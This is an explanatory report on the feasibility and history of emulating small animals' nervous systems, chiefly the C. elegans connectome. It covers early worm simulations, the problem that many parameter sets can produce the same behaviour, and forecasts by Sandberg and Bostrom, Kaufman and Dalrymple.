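# Emulating the nervous systems of small animals: feasibility, progress and forecasts

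## What it means to emulate a nervous system

Whole-brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a nervous system's internal workings as well as the behaviour they produce. The distant goal is usually a human brain, but most of what researchers can test today concerns much smaller animals, mainly the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*), the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the larval zebrafish. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm since 1986. Whether anyone has emulated the worm, or is close to doing so, depends both on experiments and on the definition of "emulate", which researchers have not fully agreed on.

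### Neurons and the signals between them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and passes a signal on. Inside the cell, the signal is a voltage across the membrane. In flies, fish and people, a typical neuron produces a spike when its voltage crosses a threshold. A spike is a brief all-or-none pulse that runs along the cell's output fibre. Biologists think that only a few worm neurons spike, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and three co-authors. The others rely on graded potentials, which are voltages that rise and fall continuously with the input. A model made of spiking units is therefore a doubtful match for a worm.

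Neurons affect one another in several ways. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the next. At a gap junction, electric current flows directly from one cell into another through a channel. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small proteins that can act over seconds to hours on cells with which the sender has no synapse. Communication outside synapses is called extrasynaptic signalling.

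The synaptic weight is the strength and sign of one neuron's effect on another through a synapse. The sign is positive if the effect excites the receiving cell and negative if it inhibits it. Weights and other properties of neurons can change with experience. This change is called plasticity, and it is how an animal learns.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. It leaves a good deal open. In the simplest kind of model, a neuron with n inputs fires when

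w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

where each x is the activity of one input neuron, each w is the weight of its connection, and θ is the threshold. From the connectome a modeller learns which connections exist, and so which weights can differ from zero. The values of the weights and thresholds have to come from somewhere else. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, made this point about the worm in *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* (2014), after news stories had credited scientists with uploading one. In the discussion below the post Kaufman agreed with a commenter that weights are probably not enough either, since one number is unlikely to describe a synapse fully and neuropeptides likely matter too.

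### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, borrowed the term "emulation" from computing, where an emulator is a program that imitates the low-level functions of another machine or program. The report uses "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that produces those results by mimicking the system's internal chain of cause and effect at some suitable level of description.

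They also gave a stricter version in mathematical form. Let a system have a state x(t) at time t. One rule, f, turns the present state and the input I into the next state, and another rule, g, turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if, in addition, F is the same rule as the original's f once each model state is matched to a state of the original.

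No model of a brain is likely to meet this standard exactly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two behave differently. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than that noise. The model would then do something the original might have done, even if the original did something else.

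Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give similar definitions on the website that accompanies their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. An emulation is a model that matches outputs by implementing the same internal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, while a simulation matches the outputs without necessarily doing so. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary is a simulation, because it can produce sentences in the diarist's style but its internal arithmetic does not correspond to the diarist's neurons.

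Writers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) calls large language models successful brain simulations. Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. By May 2026, in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons was again describing them as simulators "in a sense". Neuroscientists commonly say they are simulating a network when they mean only that they are running a model of it, whatever the model's quality.

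If silencing one neuron in an animal changes how it walks, silencing the corresponding neuron in an emulation should change the model's walking in the same way, even if nobody used that experiment to build the model. A model fitted only to the animal's walking may have no corresponding neuron, and if it has one, silencing it may not have the same effect. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of emulation, much weaker than similar responses to interference.

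### How much detail a model needs

Both sets of definitions leave the modeller to choose the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that there is some scale below which a modeller can ignore the details, a condition they called scale separation. Computers meet this condition because one can emulate their logic without modelling the currents in their circuits. In a turbulent fluid, however, the large swirls depend on the small ones, so a modeller cannot ignore the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like this.

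*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) lists eleven possible levels of detail, from models of whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the paper, most of the experts expected that emulating a human brain would require a level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry within each cell. Researchers can use small animals to test by experiment which level is needed.

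The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a model's detail on seven scales, each with four steps. A model can score high on one scale and low on another. The table gives the lowest and highest steps of each scale and the requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "minimal brain emulation".

| Scale | Lowest step | Highest step | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
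| Extent | Small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all neurons |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons | Diversity of cell types |
| Neuron model | No defined neuron model | Neurons divided into compartments | At least point neurons |
| Plasticity | Fixed network | Connections that grow and disappear | Not listed |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Not listed |
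| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |

A point neuron model treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage. The usual example is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and spikes when its voltage reaches a threshold. A compartmental model divides the cell into many pieces, each with its own voltage, so it reflects the neuron's shape. In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine alter how neurons respond to input.

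Because two rows have no requirement, a model with fixed synapses and no neuromodulators could qualify as a minimal brain emulation, even though it could not form lasting memories by changing its connections. The spike requirement also fits the worm poorly, because few of its neurons seem to produce spikes.

Schons uses a stricter standard, "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires plasticity, interacting neuromodulators, compartmental neurons and a virtual body. Schons acknowledges in *Building Brains on a Computer* that there is no official list of requirements, and no existing model contains everything on that essay's somewhat shorter list. When someone announces an emulated animal, it is therefore useful to know how far the model gets on each of these scales.

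### The animals, and how much of a brain counts as whole

The figures below come from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and, for the mouse and the human, from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Size |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, adult | About 300 | Body about 1 mm long, 0.002 mm³ |
| Fruit fly, larva | About 10,000 | Body mass grows about 200-fold during this stage |
| Zebrafish, larva | About 100,000 | Body 3.5–7.8 mm long at five days, brain 0.08 mm³ |
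| Fruit fly, adult | About 130,000–140,000 in the brain | Body 2.5–3 mm long, brain 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse, adult | About 70 million | Brain 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | About 86 billion | Brain 1–1.5 million mm³ |

The adult fly has more neurons than the larval fish in about half the volume, which makes its neurons harder to tell apart under a microscope. The fly's count depends on whether it includes the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. With the cord, the total is about 166,000 in the male.

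Some sources give the worm 302 neurons and others 300. Both numbers refer to the hermaphrodite, the usual laboratory animal (males have about 80 more). Some of the difference is due to rounding, as when Schons uses 302 in a chart and 300 in the text of the same guide. The rest is probably because the traditional count of 302 includes a pair of cells known as CAN, which have no clear synapses and which some later authors leave out. The choice makes no difference to modelling behaviour.

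The term "whole-brain" is ambiguous when applied to the worm, which has no single compact brain and only about half of its neurons in its head. Papers on "whole-brain imaging" in the worm often describe recordings of the head alone. A recording of 150 neurons can therefore cover nearly the whole brain, if "brain" means the neurons in the head, but only about half of the nervous system.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore reserves the term "whole-brain" for recordings that capture more than 90 percent of all neurons simultaneously and resolve each one separately. For the worm, that means more than 270 of 300 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues later raised the threshold on the website to at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The volume condition makes sense because the missing neurons may all be in one place. Ten percent of a larval zebrafish's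 neurons is about 10,000 cells, while one reconstructed piece of its brainstem, with circuits that control eye position, has only about 3,000.

No recording has met even the lower standard. In the 2025 survey, the best coverage was around 80 percent for the larval zebrafish and 50 percent for the worm. The figure for the fly depends on the resolution required. The survey gives up to 68 percent, but not quite at the resolution of single neurons, while Schons counts only recordings that separate the cells and puts the fly at about 1 percent.

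### Recording, mapping and modelling

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, brain emulation requires recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and building a working model from both kinds of data.

Researchers record neural activity in living animals. They either insert electrodes or engineer neurons to make a fluorescent protein whose brightness changes with the neurons' activity, and film those changes. Mapping uses dead brain tissue, which technicians usually cut into extremely thin slices and photograph with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

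Modelling starts with equations for the neurons, each with adjustable numbers such as the strength of a synapse or the time a cell needs to recover after firing. Researchers tune these numbers until the model neurons behave like the recorded ones. Even a single model neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of these numbers, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*. A modern laptop can simulate a brain on the scale of an insect's, so computing power is not the obstacle for small animals. Schons says the difficulty is getting enough data to set the numbers correctly.

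Sandberg and Bostrom had also named three capabilities, but theirs were scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. They did not list recording a living brain, and they expected software to estimate the necessary parameters from the scan, including those that determine how a synapse behaves. The 2025 list adds recording, which reflects how hard that estimation has proved. An electron microscope image shows that a synapse exists and roughly how large it is, but researchers still cannot reliably infer its strength from the image.

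Mapping an animal's wiring destroys its brain, so anyone who also wants activity data from that animal must finish recording first. Such paired datasets are rare, and most models combine the wiring of one individual with activity recorded in others.

### A model of a species and a copy of one animal

A model assembled in this way describes a typical worm or fly rather than a particular one. Whether that is good enough depends on the aim. Sandberg and Bostrom place the two aims at different levels on their scale of success. A "species generic" emulation produces the full range of behaviour typical of the species and has its full capacity to learn. An "individual" emulation's activity resembles that of one particular brain more closely than that of any other, and if the brain belonged to an animal, someone familiar with the animal should be able to recognise it from the emulation. The popular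 word "upload" properly refers to an individual emulation.

The minimal emulation of 2025 can fall short of both, because the species-generic level already requires learning. If its synapses are fixed, it would fit better one level lower, as what Sandberg and Bostrom called a "functional" emulation, which produces a substantial range of the brain's basic activity, such as states of sleep and waking.

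Even worms differ from one another. They have roughly the same neurons, and roughly the same neurons touch, but later comparisons found more variety in the synapses than Kaufman's claim that every worm has the same fixed pattern of connections implies. As many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. How much of this variation matters for behaviour is unknown. Genetically identical flies also keep individual habits for days, such as a tendency to turn left or right.

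Learning adds differences that an experimenter can control, and Kaufman built a test on it. Worms can learn that a certain temperature means food and then seek that temperature out. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, Kaufman argued, so the weights must change. The test in *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* has these steps:

1. Train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way, and a second group to respond in another.
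2. Scan the worms of both groups and build a model from each scan.
3. Present the simulated stimulus to the models, and see whether each responds as its own worm did.

Kaufman would also want the models to be able to learn in similar ways after the scan. The worm simulations of 2014 could not have met either requirement, because their weights were fixed and nobody had measured them in an individual animal. In one simulation, a search algorithm had found weights that produced wormlike movement.

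A generic model cannot pass this test, because it would produce the same result for both groups, however lifelike its crawling. Comparing groups also helps because any two worms differ in their wiring before training, and only a difference that follows the training counts as a memory. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model's equations might be wrong or the scan might have missed whatever physical change held the memory. In the second case, even a perfect map of the connections would not have been enough.

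## The worm's wiring diagram and the first simulations, 1986 to 2010

The worm's wiring diagram began as part of a genetics project. In the 1960s Sydney Brenner, a biologist at the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, wanted to learn how genes build a nervous system and how that system produces behaviour. He planned to breed mutants that behaved oddly and look for what had changed in their neurons, which required a complete description of the normal wiring. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), Brenner thought the fruit fly, with some 100,000 neurons, was too complex, and he chose *C. elegans* after trying a range of tiny invertebrates, some from local ponds.

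### Tracing the neurons by hand

A light microscope cannot show synapses, so the group sliced worms for an electron microscope. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) describes slices about 50 nanometres thick. At that thickness, a whole worm yields about 20,000 slices. The group photographed every slice where nerve fibres were dense, and usually every third slice elsewhere. The most important dense region was the nerve ring, a loop of fibres around the throat that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain. Most of the reconstruction came from about 8,000 prints.

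To trace a fibre, the group labelled its cross-section in one print, found and labelled the same fibre in the next, and carried on until the fibre ended or reached a cell body. They then followed each fibre through its prints again and listed its synapses. Every synapse should appear in two lists, one for each cell it joins, so they re-examined any that appeared in only one.

Brenner had expected a computer to do much of this work, and in 1969 he hired John White, a new physics graduate, to program one. The computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, and White's system never worked well enough. White and Eileen Southgate, a technician, traced the neurons with coloured pens instead. The 450-page manuscript was finished in 1984, 15 years after White arrived, and published in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for all 302.

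Most mistakes were slips of attention. In a long bundle of similar fibres, a tracer could swap the labels of two neighbours without noticing. The swap usually showed up later as something improbable, such as a fibre with two cell bodies or a neuron that did not match its counterpart on the other side of the body. The group then went back to the prints to find the error.

White and colleagues assembled the map from four overlapping series of slices from different animals. One was a male, used for a stretch of the rear body that nobody had reconstructed in a hermaphrodite. They used a fifth series, from a larva, to check the nerve ring. They considered it safe to combine animals because they could match the cells and connections wherever two series overlapped. The map therefore shows a typical worm's wiring, and probably no individual worm matched it exactly.

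The 1986 wiring diagram sorts the worm's 302 neurons into 118 classes and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, which are the contacts between neurons and muscles. White and colleagues warned that the diagram was unlikely to match the working connections exactly, partly because some peptides seemed to act at a distance and would leave no visible contact.

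### What biologists learned from the map

Biologists found the map useful almost at once, though mostly in combination with other experiments. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston, who both worked with Brenner, used it to explain why a worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. They used a laser to kill certain neurons just under the skin that looked like touch receptors, and the worms stopped responding to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. On the map, the touch neurons in the head connect to the circuit for backward movement, and those in the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement. Other laser experiments confirmed which neurons belonged to which circuit.

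More complicated behaviour was harder to infer from the wiring. In a 2012 debate covered in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon argued that the "connectome by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, replied that her laboratory consulted the diagrams for hypotheses in every experiment. The two claims are compatible. Even for the touch circuit, one of the map's best successes, Chalfie and Sulston had to kill neurons with a laser to find out what they did.

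### Later maps

The 1986 map lacked connection details for 58 motor neurons, the cells that drive muscles, in the worm's ventral nerve cord. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, filled in most of these details from White's original photographs and handwritten notes, and rephotographed some of the old slices. They added or updated more than 3,000 contacts. The final version, published in 2011, covers 279 neurons. It leaves out the 20 in the pharynx (the worm's feeding organ) and three that have no synapses with other neurons. It includes 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 neuromuscular junctions. Varshney and colleagues estimated that it was about 90 percent complete, and thought many gap junctions were still missing because they are hard to see.

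Emmons's group mapped the male's tail in 2012, and in 2019 Cook, Emmons and colleagues published new diagrams of both sexes. Lab Manager's *First Complete Wiring Diagram of an Animal's Nervous System* reports that the male has 385 neurons. In 2021 Witvliet and colleagues mapped the brains of eight hermaphrodites at ages from hatching to adulthood, so biologists could compare the wiring of different individuals and follow its growth.

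Better maps of this kind correct the list of connections but do not determine their weights. Varshney and colleagues could not tell from the photographs whether a synapse was excitatory or inhibitory, so for most of their analysis they treated all synapses as positive. They also gave every contact the same weight, whatever its apparent size. Where one neuron released its transmitter next to two others, they could not tell which one received it, so they counted a connection to each.

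### An equation for a worm neuron

Because most worm neurons rely on graded potentials, modellers commonly use an equation of this form for neuron i:

Cᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Gᵢ(Vᵢ − Eᵢ) − Σⱼ gᵢⱼ s(Vⱼ)(Vᵢ − Eᵢⱼ) − Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(Vᵢ − Vⱼ) + Iᵢ

s(V) = 1 / (1 + exp((θ − V)/Δ))

The left-hand side is the rate at which charge builds up on the cell's membrane. On the right, the first term is a leak that pulls the voltage back towards its resting value. The second term adds up the currents through chemical synapses from every other neuron j. Each synapse pulls Vᵢ towards its own target voltage Eᵢⱼ, and the pull grows smoothly from zero to its maximum as the sending neuron's voltage rises, so the sending neuron doesn't need to spike. The third term is the current through gap junctions, which is proportional to the difference in voltage between the two cells. The last term is input from outside the network, such as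 a touch.

| Symbol | Meaning | What the connectome supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Cᵢ, Gᵢ, Eᵢ | Capacitance, leak and resting voltage of the cell | Nothing |
| gᵢⱼ | Maximum strength of the chemical connection from j to i | Whether it exists, and the number of contacts |
| Eᵢⱼ | Target voltage, which makes the connection excitatory or inhibitory | Nothing |
| θ, Δ | Voltage at which the synapse is half active, and how sharply it turns on | Nothing |
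| hᵢⱼ | Strength of the gap junctions between i and j | Whether they exist, and how many there are |
| Iᵢ | Input from the senses or an experimenter | Which neurons have sensory endings, but not the size of the input |

The 279 neurons have 2,194 one-way chemical connections, each made up of one or more synapses, and 514 gap-junction connections. If every cell and connection had its own values, the equation would need more than 5,700 numbers, even with a single θ and Δ for the whole worm. Modellers reduce the total by making cells share values. For example, they may assume all contacts are equally strong, so that gᵢⱼ is the number of contacts multiplied by a constant.

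### One diagram, two directions

The missing signs alone can reverse a behaviour. Take a touch neuron T with one connection to a neuron F, which drives forward movement, and one to a neuron B, which drives backward movement. Suppose the worm goes forward if F has the higher voltage and backward if B does. There are no gap junctions, both cells rest at −60 millivolts, excitatory synapses pull towards 0 and inhibitory ones towards −80. When a touch fully activates T, each voltage settles at

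V = (−60G + gE) / (G + g)

where E is 0 or −80. If the synapse is as strong as the leak (g = G), an excited cell settles at −30 and an inhibited one at −70. The same wiring diagram then allows four outcomes:

| T to F | T to B | Voltage of F | Voltage of B | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excites | Inhibits | −30 | −70 | Forward |
| Inhibits | Excites | −70 | −30 | Backward |
| Excites | Excites | −30 | −30 | None |
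| Inhibits | Inhibits | −70 | −70 | None |

Each of the worm's 2,194 chemical connections can be excitatory or inhibitory, so there are 2²¹⁹⁴, or about 10⁶⁶⁰, ways to assign the signs. If each neuron had the same sign at all its synapses, the number would fall to at most 2²⁷⁹, or about 10⁸⁴, but that assumption is risky because the sign also depends on the receptors of the receiving cell. Modellers start from the transmitter that each neuron releases. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from 2026, reports that researchers commonly treat 26 neurons as inhibitory because they release the transmitter GABA, and that the electrical recordings needed to confirm the signs are still lacking.

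The worm's direction also depends on how strong the synapses are. If T excites both cells but its synapse on F is twice as strong, F settles at −20 and the worm goes forward. The worm also goes forward if T inhibits both cells and its synapse on B is twice as strong, because B falls to about −73 while F stays at −70. Seeing this worm go forward after a touch therefore rules out only one of the four rows, the one in which T inhibits F and excites B.

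### The first simulations

The first modellers to use the map chose a part of the worm for which they could borrow some of the numbers the map lacked. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdős (a physicist, not the mathematician) began with the mechanics of crawling. Their model, presented in *Theory of the locomotion of nematodes* (1991), includes the pressure inside the worm, the elasticity of its skin, the pull of its muscles and friction with the ground. They proposed that stretch receptors, which respond when the body bends, set the pattern of muscle activity. When they solved the equations of motion, such patterns propelled the simulated worm.

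The second part of *Theory of the locomotion of nematodes*, published in 1993, added the neurons. Among other things, the wiring diagram had not shown the strengths, signs and speeds of the synapses or the electrical properties of the membranes (Niebur 2008, lecture slides). Where they had no data for *C. elegans*, Niebur and Erdős used measurements from *Ascaris*, a parasitic relative about a hundred times as long, whose neurons are large enough for electrodes. They also tested the neural model on *Ascaris* and quantitatively reproduced experimental results from that animal.

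For *C. elegans*, the model predicted that signals should travel at 8 to 30 centimetres per second along the interneurons, which link other neurons and here run the length of the body. The wave of bending in a crawling worm travels at about 0.2 centimetres per second, so it cannot simply be following a signal down these cells. Niebur and Erdős argued that stretch receptors are the most likely cause, with the bend in one part of the body triggering the next. The simulated worm could crawl forward and backward at different speeds, and could stop and start again. But the model covered only about 60 neurons, relied on an added rhythm generator at each end of the body to steer, and ran the forward and backward circuits separately. In 2008 Niebur still listed the inhibitory motor neurons and the senses as future work.

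Later experiments supported the central guess. According to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, researchers held living worms in set postures in tiny channels and tracked neural activity with fluorescent proteins. Bending one part of the body activated motor neurons and muscles just behind it. However, *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* (2018) showed in a model built on the worm's anatomy that circuits in the ventral cord could also generate a rhythm without feedback from the body, and noted that the worm might use several mechanisms together.

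Two projects of the late 1990s aimed to simulate the whole worm. *The perfect C. elegans project* (1998), by Hiroaki Kitano, Shugo Hamahashi and Sean Luke, argued that biologists had collected enough data to start building synthetic models of the worm. The project aimed eventually to model the structure and function of all its cells. Kaufman (2011), in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, found that the simulation was incomplete when this first report came out, and found nothing later from the project. The second project, NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, planned to include the body, every neuron and synapse, and all the senses. Kaufman found no paper on the finished simulation and could not tell whether the project was ever funded. An earlier version of Kaufman's survey lists several papers by Oregon researchers, but on the narrower subject of how worms find their way towards chemicals.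 Neither project produced a working model of the whole worm, so neither got as far as testing values for the missing numbers.

The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got further. In 2005, Michiyo Suzuki, Toshio Tsuji and colleagues published two papers, one on a moving body driven by neural oscillators and one on the circuits that control movement. When they simulated a poke on the head, the virtual worm backed away. They had the wiring but not the connection weights, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to search for weights that would make the worm respond correctly, which Kaufman called "kind of cheating". According to a history of these projects in the magazine Asterisk, the model did little besides respond to the poke.

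The virtual worm showed that a network with roughly the right wiring can produce this withdrawal. The withdrawal is no evidence that the network's weights resemble those in a real worm, because the algorithm chose them to produce it. Kaufman also notes that the early simulations applied the same friction at every point and ignored how the worm's body weight is distributed, so their worms could not have moved normally. Groups at the universities of Leeds and Tulsa proposed better bodies in 2009 and 2010. As of 2010, nobody had a model of the worm's whole nervous system with measured weights.

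### Why matching the behaviour is not enough

Research on crabs and lobsters suggests that more than one set of weights can usually produce the same behaviour, so a search like Hiroshima's could find weights that work but differ from the worm's. In these animals, a group of about 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the movements of the stomach. Its cells are large enough for electrodes and its rhythms are regular, so researchers know much more about its connections than about the worm's.

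Even the same neuron varies from one crab to another. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances (how easily each current crosses the membrane) in the same identified neuron in 22 preparations and found that each varied about three- to fourfold.

The usual way to deal with such variation is to average the measurements, and Golowasch and colleagues tested whether that works. They built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances and picked out the 164 that fired one spike per burst. A neuron built from the average values of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. They also built 500 neurons with values within one standard deviation of the average and with the same correlations, and only 28 percent of these fired a single spike.

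The average failed because a neuron fired a single spike if either its sodium conductance or one of its potassium conductances was low. On a graph of the two conductances, the single-spike neurons form an L, and their average lies in the empty corner between the arms, where neither conductance is low. Averaging did work for neurons that fired several spikes, but failure is a serious risk for a worm model that combines numbers from different animals.

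Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled a whole circuit, the part of the lobster ganglion that produces a three-step rhythm, using three model neurons and seven synapses. All seven synapses were inhibitory, so their signs were fixed. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each neuron.

About 20 percent of the circuits fired in the right order. To find which of these were lobster-like, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average, and 452,516 circuits passed. The passing circuits included every possible combination of the model neurons. Six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested, while the seventh had to be weak.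 Two circuits with very similar rhythms differed by a factor of at least three in every conductance that Prinz and colleagues compared.

The fit ruled out almost 98 percent of the circuits, but it did not narrow most synapses to a particular strength. Prinz and colleagues pointed out that a real circuit also has to work when neuromodulators change its neurons and synapses, and that this might exclude more combinations. Matching the rhythm more closely does not seem to narrow the parameters much. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), simplified circuits with closely matched timing still differed greatly, and seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94 percent of the allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 study of 100 versions of the lobster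 model, found that the rhythm withstands changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons themselves. If so, the rhythm contains relatively little information about synaptic strengths, which a worm modeller needs to find.

The worm has thousands of connections, and the Hiroshima group had far less behavioural data to fit their model to than 15 measured features of a rhythm. More recordings would help, but Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that even recordings of neural activity often fail to determine a model's parameters unless researchers also interfere with the neurons. In the three-neuron example, a researcher who stimulated T and recorded F would learn the sign of that connection. Doing the same across a whole worm would require stimulating and recording hundreds of cells, and according to Asterisk, researchers using electrodes could manage about three at a time.

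## The forecasts and projects of 2008 to 2018

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, worm modellers had a nearly complete wiring diagram but no measured weights. The roadmap is mainly about the human brain. Small animals matter in it because scanning, interpretation and simulation would first have to work together in them.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted their proposal to be testable. They borrowed a rule from the writer Nick Szabo: anyone who proposes an untried technology should list the assumptions that nobody has tested in a laboratory, and design experiments to test them. Their milestones serve this purpose, and several concern simple organisms:

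- **Organism simulation:** a model of a whole animal, including its body and surroundings, built from general data about the species.
- **Complete inventory:** a database of everything in a nervous system at some level of detail. For *C. elegans*, this would add the electrical properties of the cells and synapses to the wiring.
- **Emulation of a eutelic organism:** an emulation of an animal with a fixed set of neurons, such as *C. elegans*, from data that an automated process extracts from a tissue sample.
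- **Invertebrate emulation:** an emulation of a snail or an insect that can learn. If the animal had training before the scan, researchers could check whether the emulation kept the trained responses.

Mice or rats come next, then larger mammals, then humans. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no dates for these steps. They thought researchers might skip the worm, whose small neurons make electrical recording difficult, and suggested freshwater snails and fruit flies as promising alternatives.

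The roadmap's detailed dates are for computers. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing a human brain would need, then extended price trends to find the year when $1 million would buy it. One of these levels, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into compartments and tracks their voltages and currents. The estimate for it was

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations per step × 10⁴ steps per second = 10²² operations per second

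Computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years if they went by supercomputer prices, and every 6.4 years if they went by ordinary computers. The first trend gave 2033 for a human brain and the second gave 2068. A smaller brain needs less computing, so its date is earlier by

T × log₁₀(human synapses / animal synapses)

where T is 3.7 or 6.4 years. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so its date is about 11 or 19 years earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom also gave differences for two invertebrates. Subtracting them all from the human dates gives these years:

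| Brain | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2033 | 2068 |
| Mouse | 2022 | 2049 |
| Honey bee | 2003 | 2017 |
| *Aplysia*, a sea slug | 1997 | 2007 |

These are the earliest years in which someone with $1 million could run such a model in real time, assuming they had the model. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if the electrophysiology level was detailed enough, and that emulation of simple mammals would be possible one or two decades earlier.

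The calculation leaves out the time needed to get the data. Sandberg and Bostrom knew this was a weak point. They thought the hardest technologies to forecast included using images to measure how neurons function and estimating neurons' parameters automatically, because few researchers worked on them and little else was driving their development. Even so, they expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the most likely limits on large-scale emulation. Neither was limiting emulation of the worm, whose few neurons White and colleagues had mapped 22 years earlier.

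### Kaufman's estimate

In 2011 Kaufman looked for successful worm simulations, expecting to find some, but found only the stalled projects of the 1990s and 2000s. This made Kaufman much more pessimistic about emulating people. In the first version of the survey, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, Kaufman wrote that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

Kaufman explained the figure in the comments. Researchers had had the worm's wiring for 25 years and might need another ten to simulate the animal. A human might require 100 times as much discovery and innovation, but early successes might attract ten times as many people to the work. That gives

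100 × (25 + 10) / 10 = 350 years

On 2 November 2011 Kaufman published a revised version, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*. Kaufman now counted 15 years of work on the worm instead of 25, because the first attempts at a full simulation dated from the 1990s. This change lowered the result to 250 years. Kaufman warned of "huge uncertainties" and settled on the weaker claim that nobody would upload a person this century. Kaufman also forecast a simulation of the worm in about ten years, around 2021.

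The factor of 100 was a guess, and some readers on LessWrong challenged it. One compared the problem to the Human Genome Project, where most of the work had gone into developing the methods. Kaufman replied that methods developed for the worm would not be nearly enough for people. Worms are transparent and so thin that chemicals reach every cell easily. They also have few inputs and outputs, and they learn little. Kaufman agreed that this was not strong evidence.

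Another reader thought most of the difficulty lay in understanding individual cells, however many there were. In that case a worm emulation would arrive only shortly before emulations of larger brains, and a long delay with the worm would not imply a much longer one afterwards. Under Kaufman's formula, by contrast, each extra year spent on the worm adds ten years to the human estimate. A third reader objected that the estimate must be very uncertain if finding a successful worm simulation ten years later would have moved the human date by centuries.

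### Dalrymple's forecast

David Dalrymple, an MIT graduate student who was already trying to emulate the worm, replied in the same discussion. He agreed that the earlier projects had failed but thought they had used the wrong data. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols erased, leaving only the wires. The erased symbols correspond to the strengths, signs and thresholds in the equation for a worm neuron, none of which the connectome supplies.

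Dalrymple proposed to recover them by experiment. Researchers would disturb individual neurons thousands of times, record the effects on the rest of the network, and use a statistical model to choose each new disturbance. Optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light, had just made this reasonable to attempt. The worm suited the method because it is transparent, easy to modify genetically and almost identical from one individual to the next. Dalrymple also saw difficulties: the worm's round body bends light like a lens, its neurons lie at different depths, and its nervous system has little symmetry. He was optimistic that clever optics and computing would overcome these difficulties.

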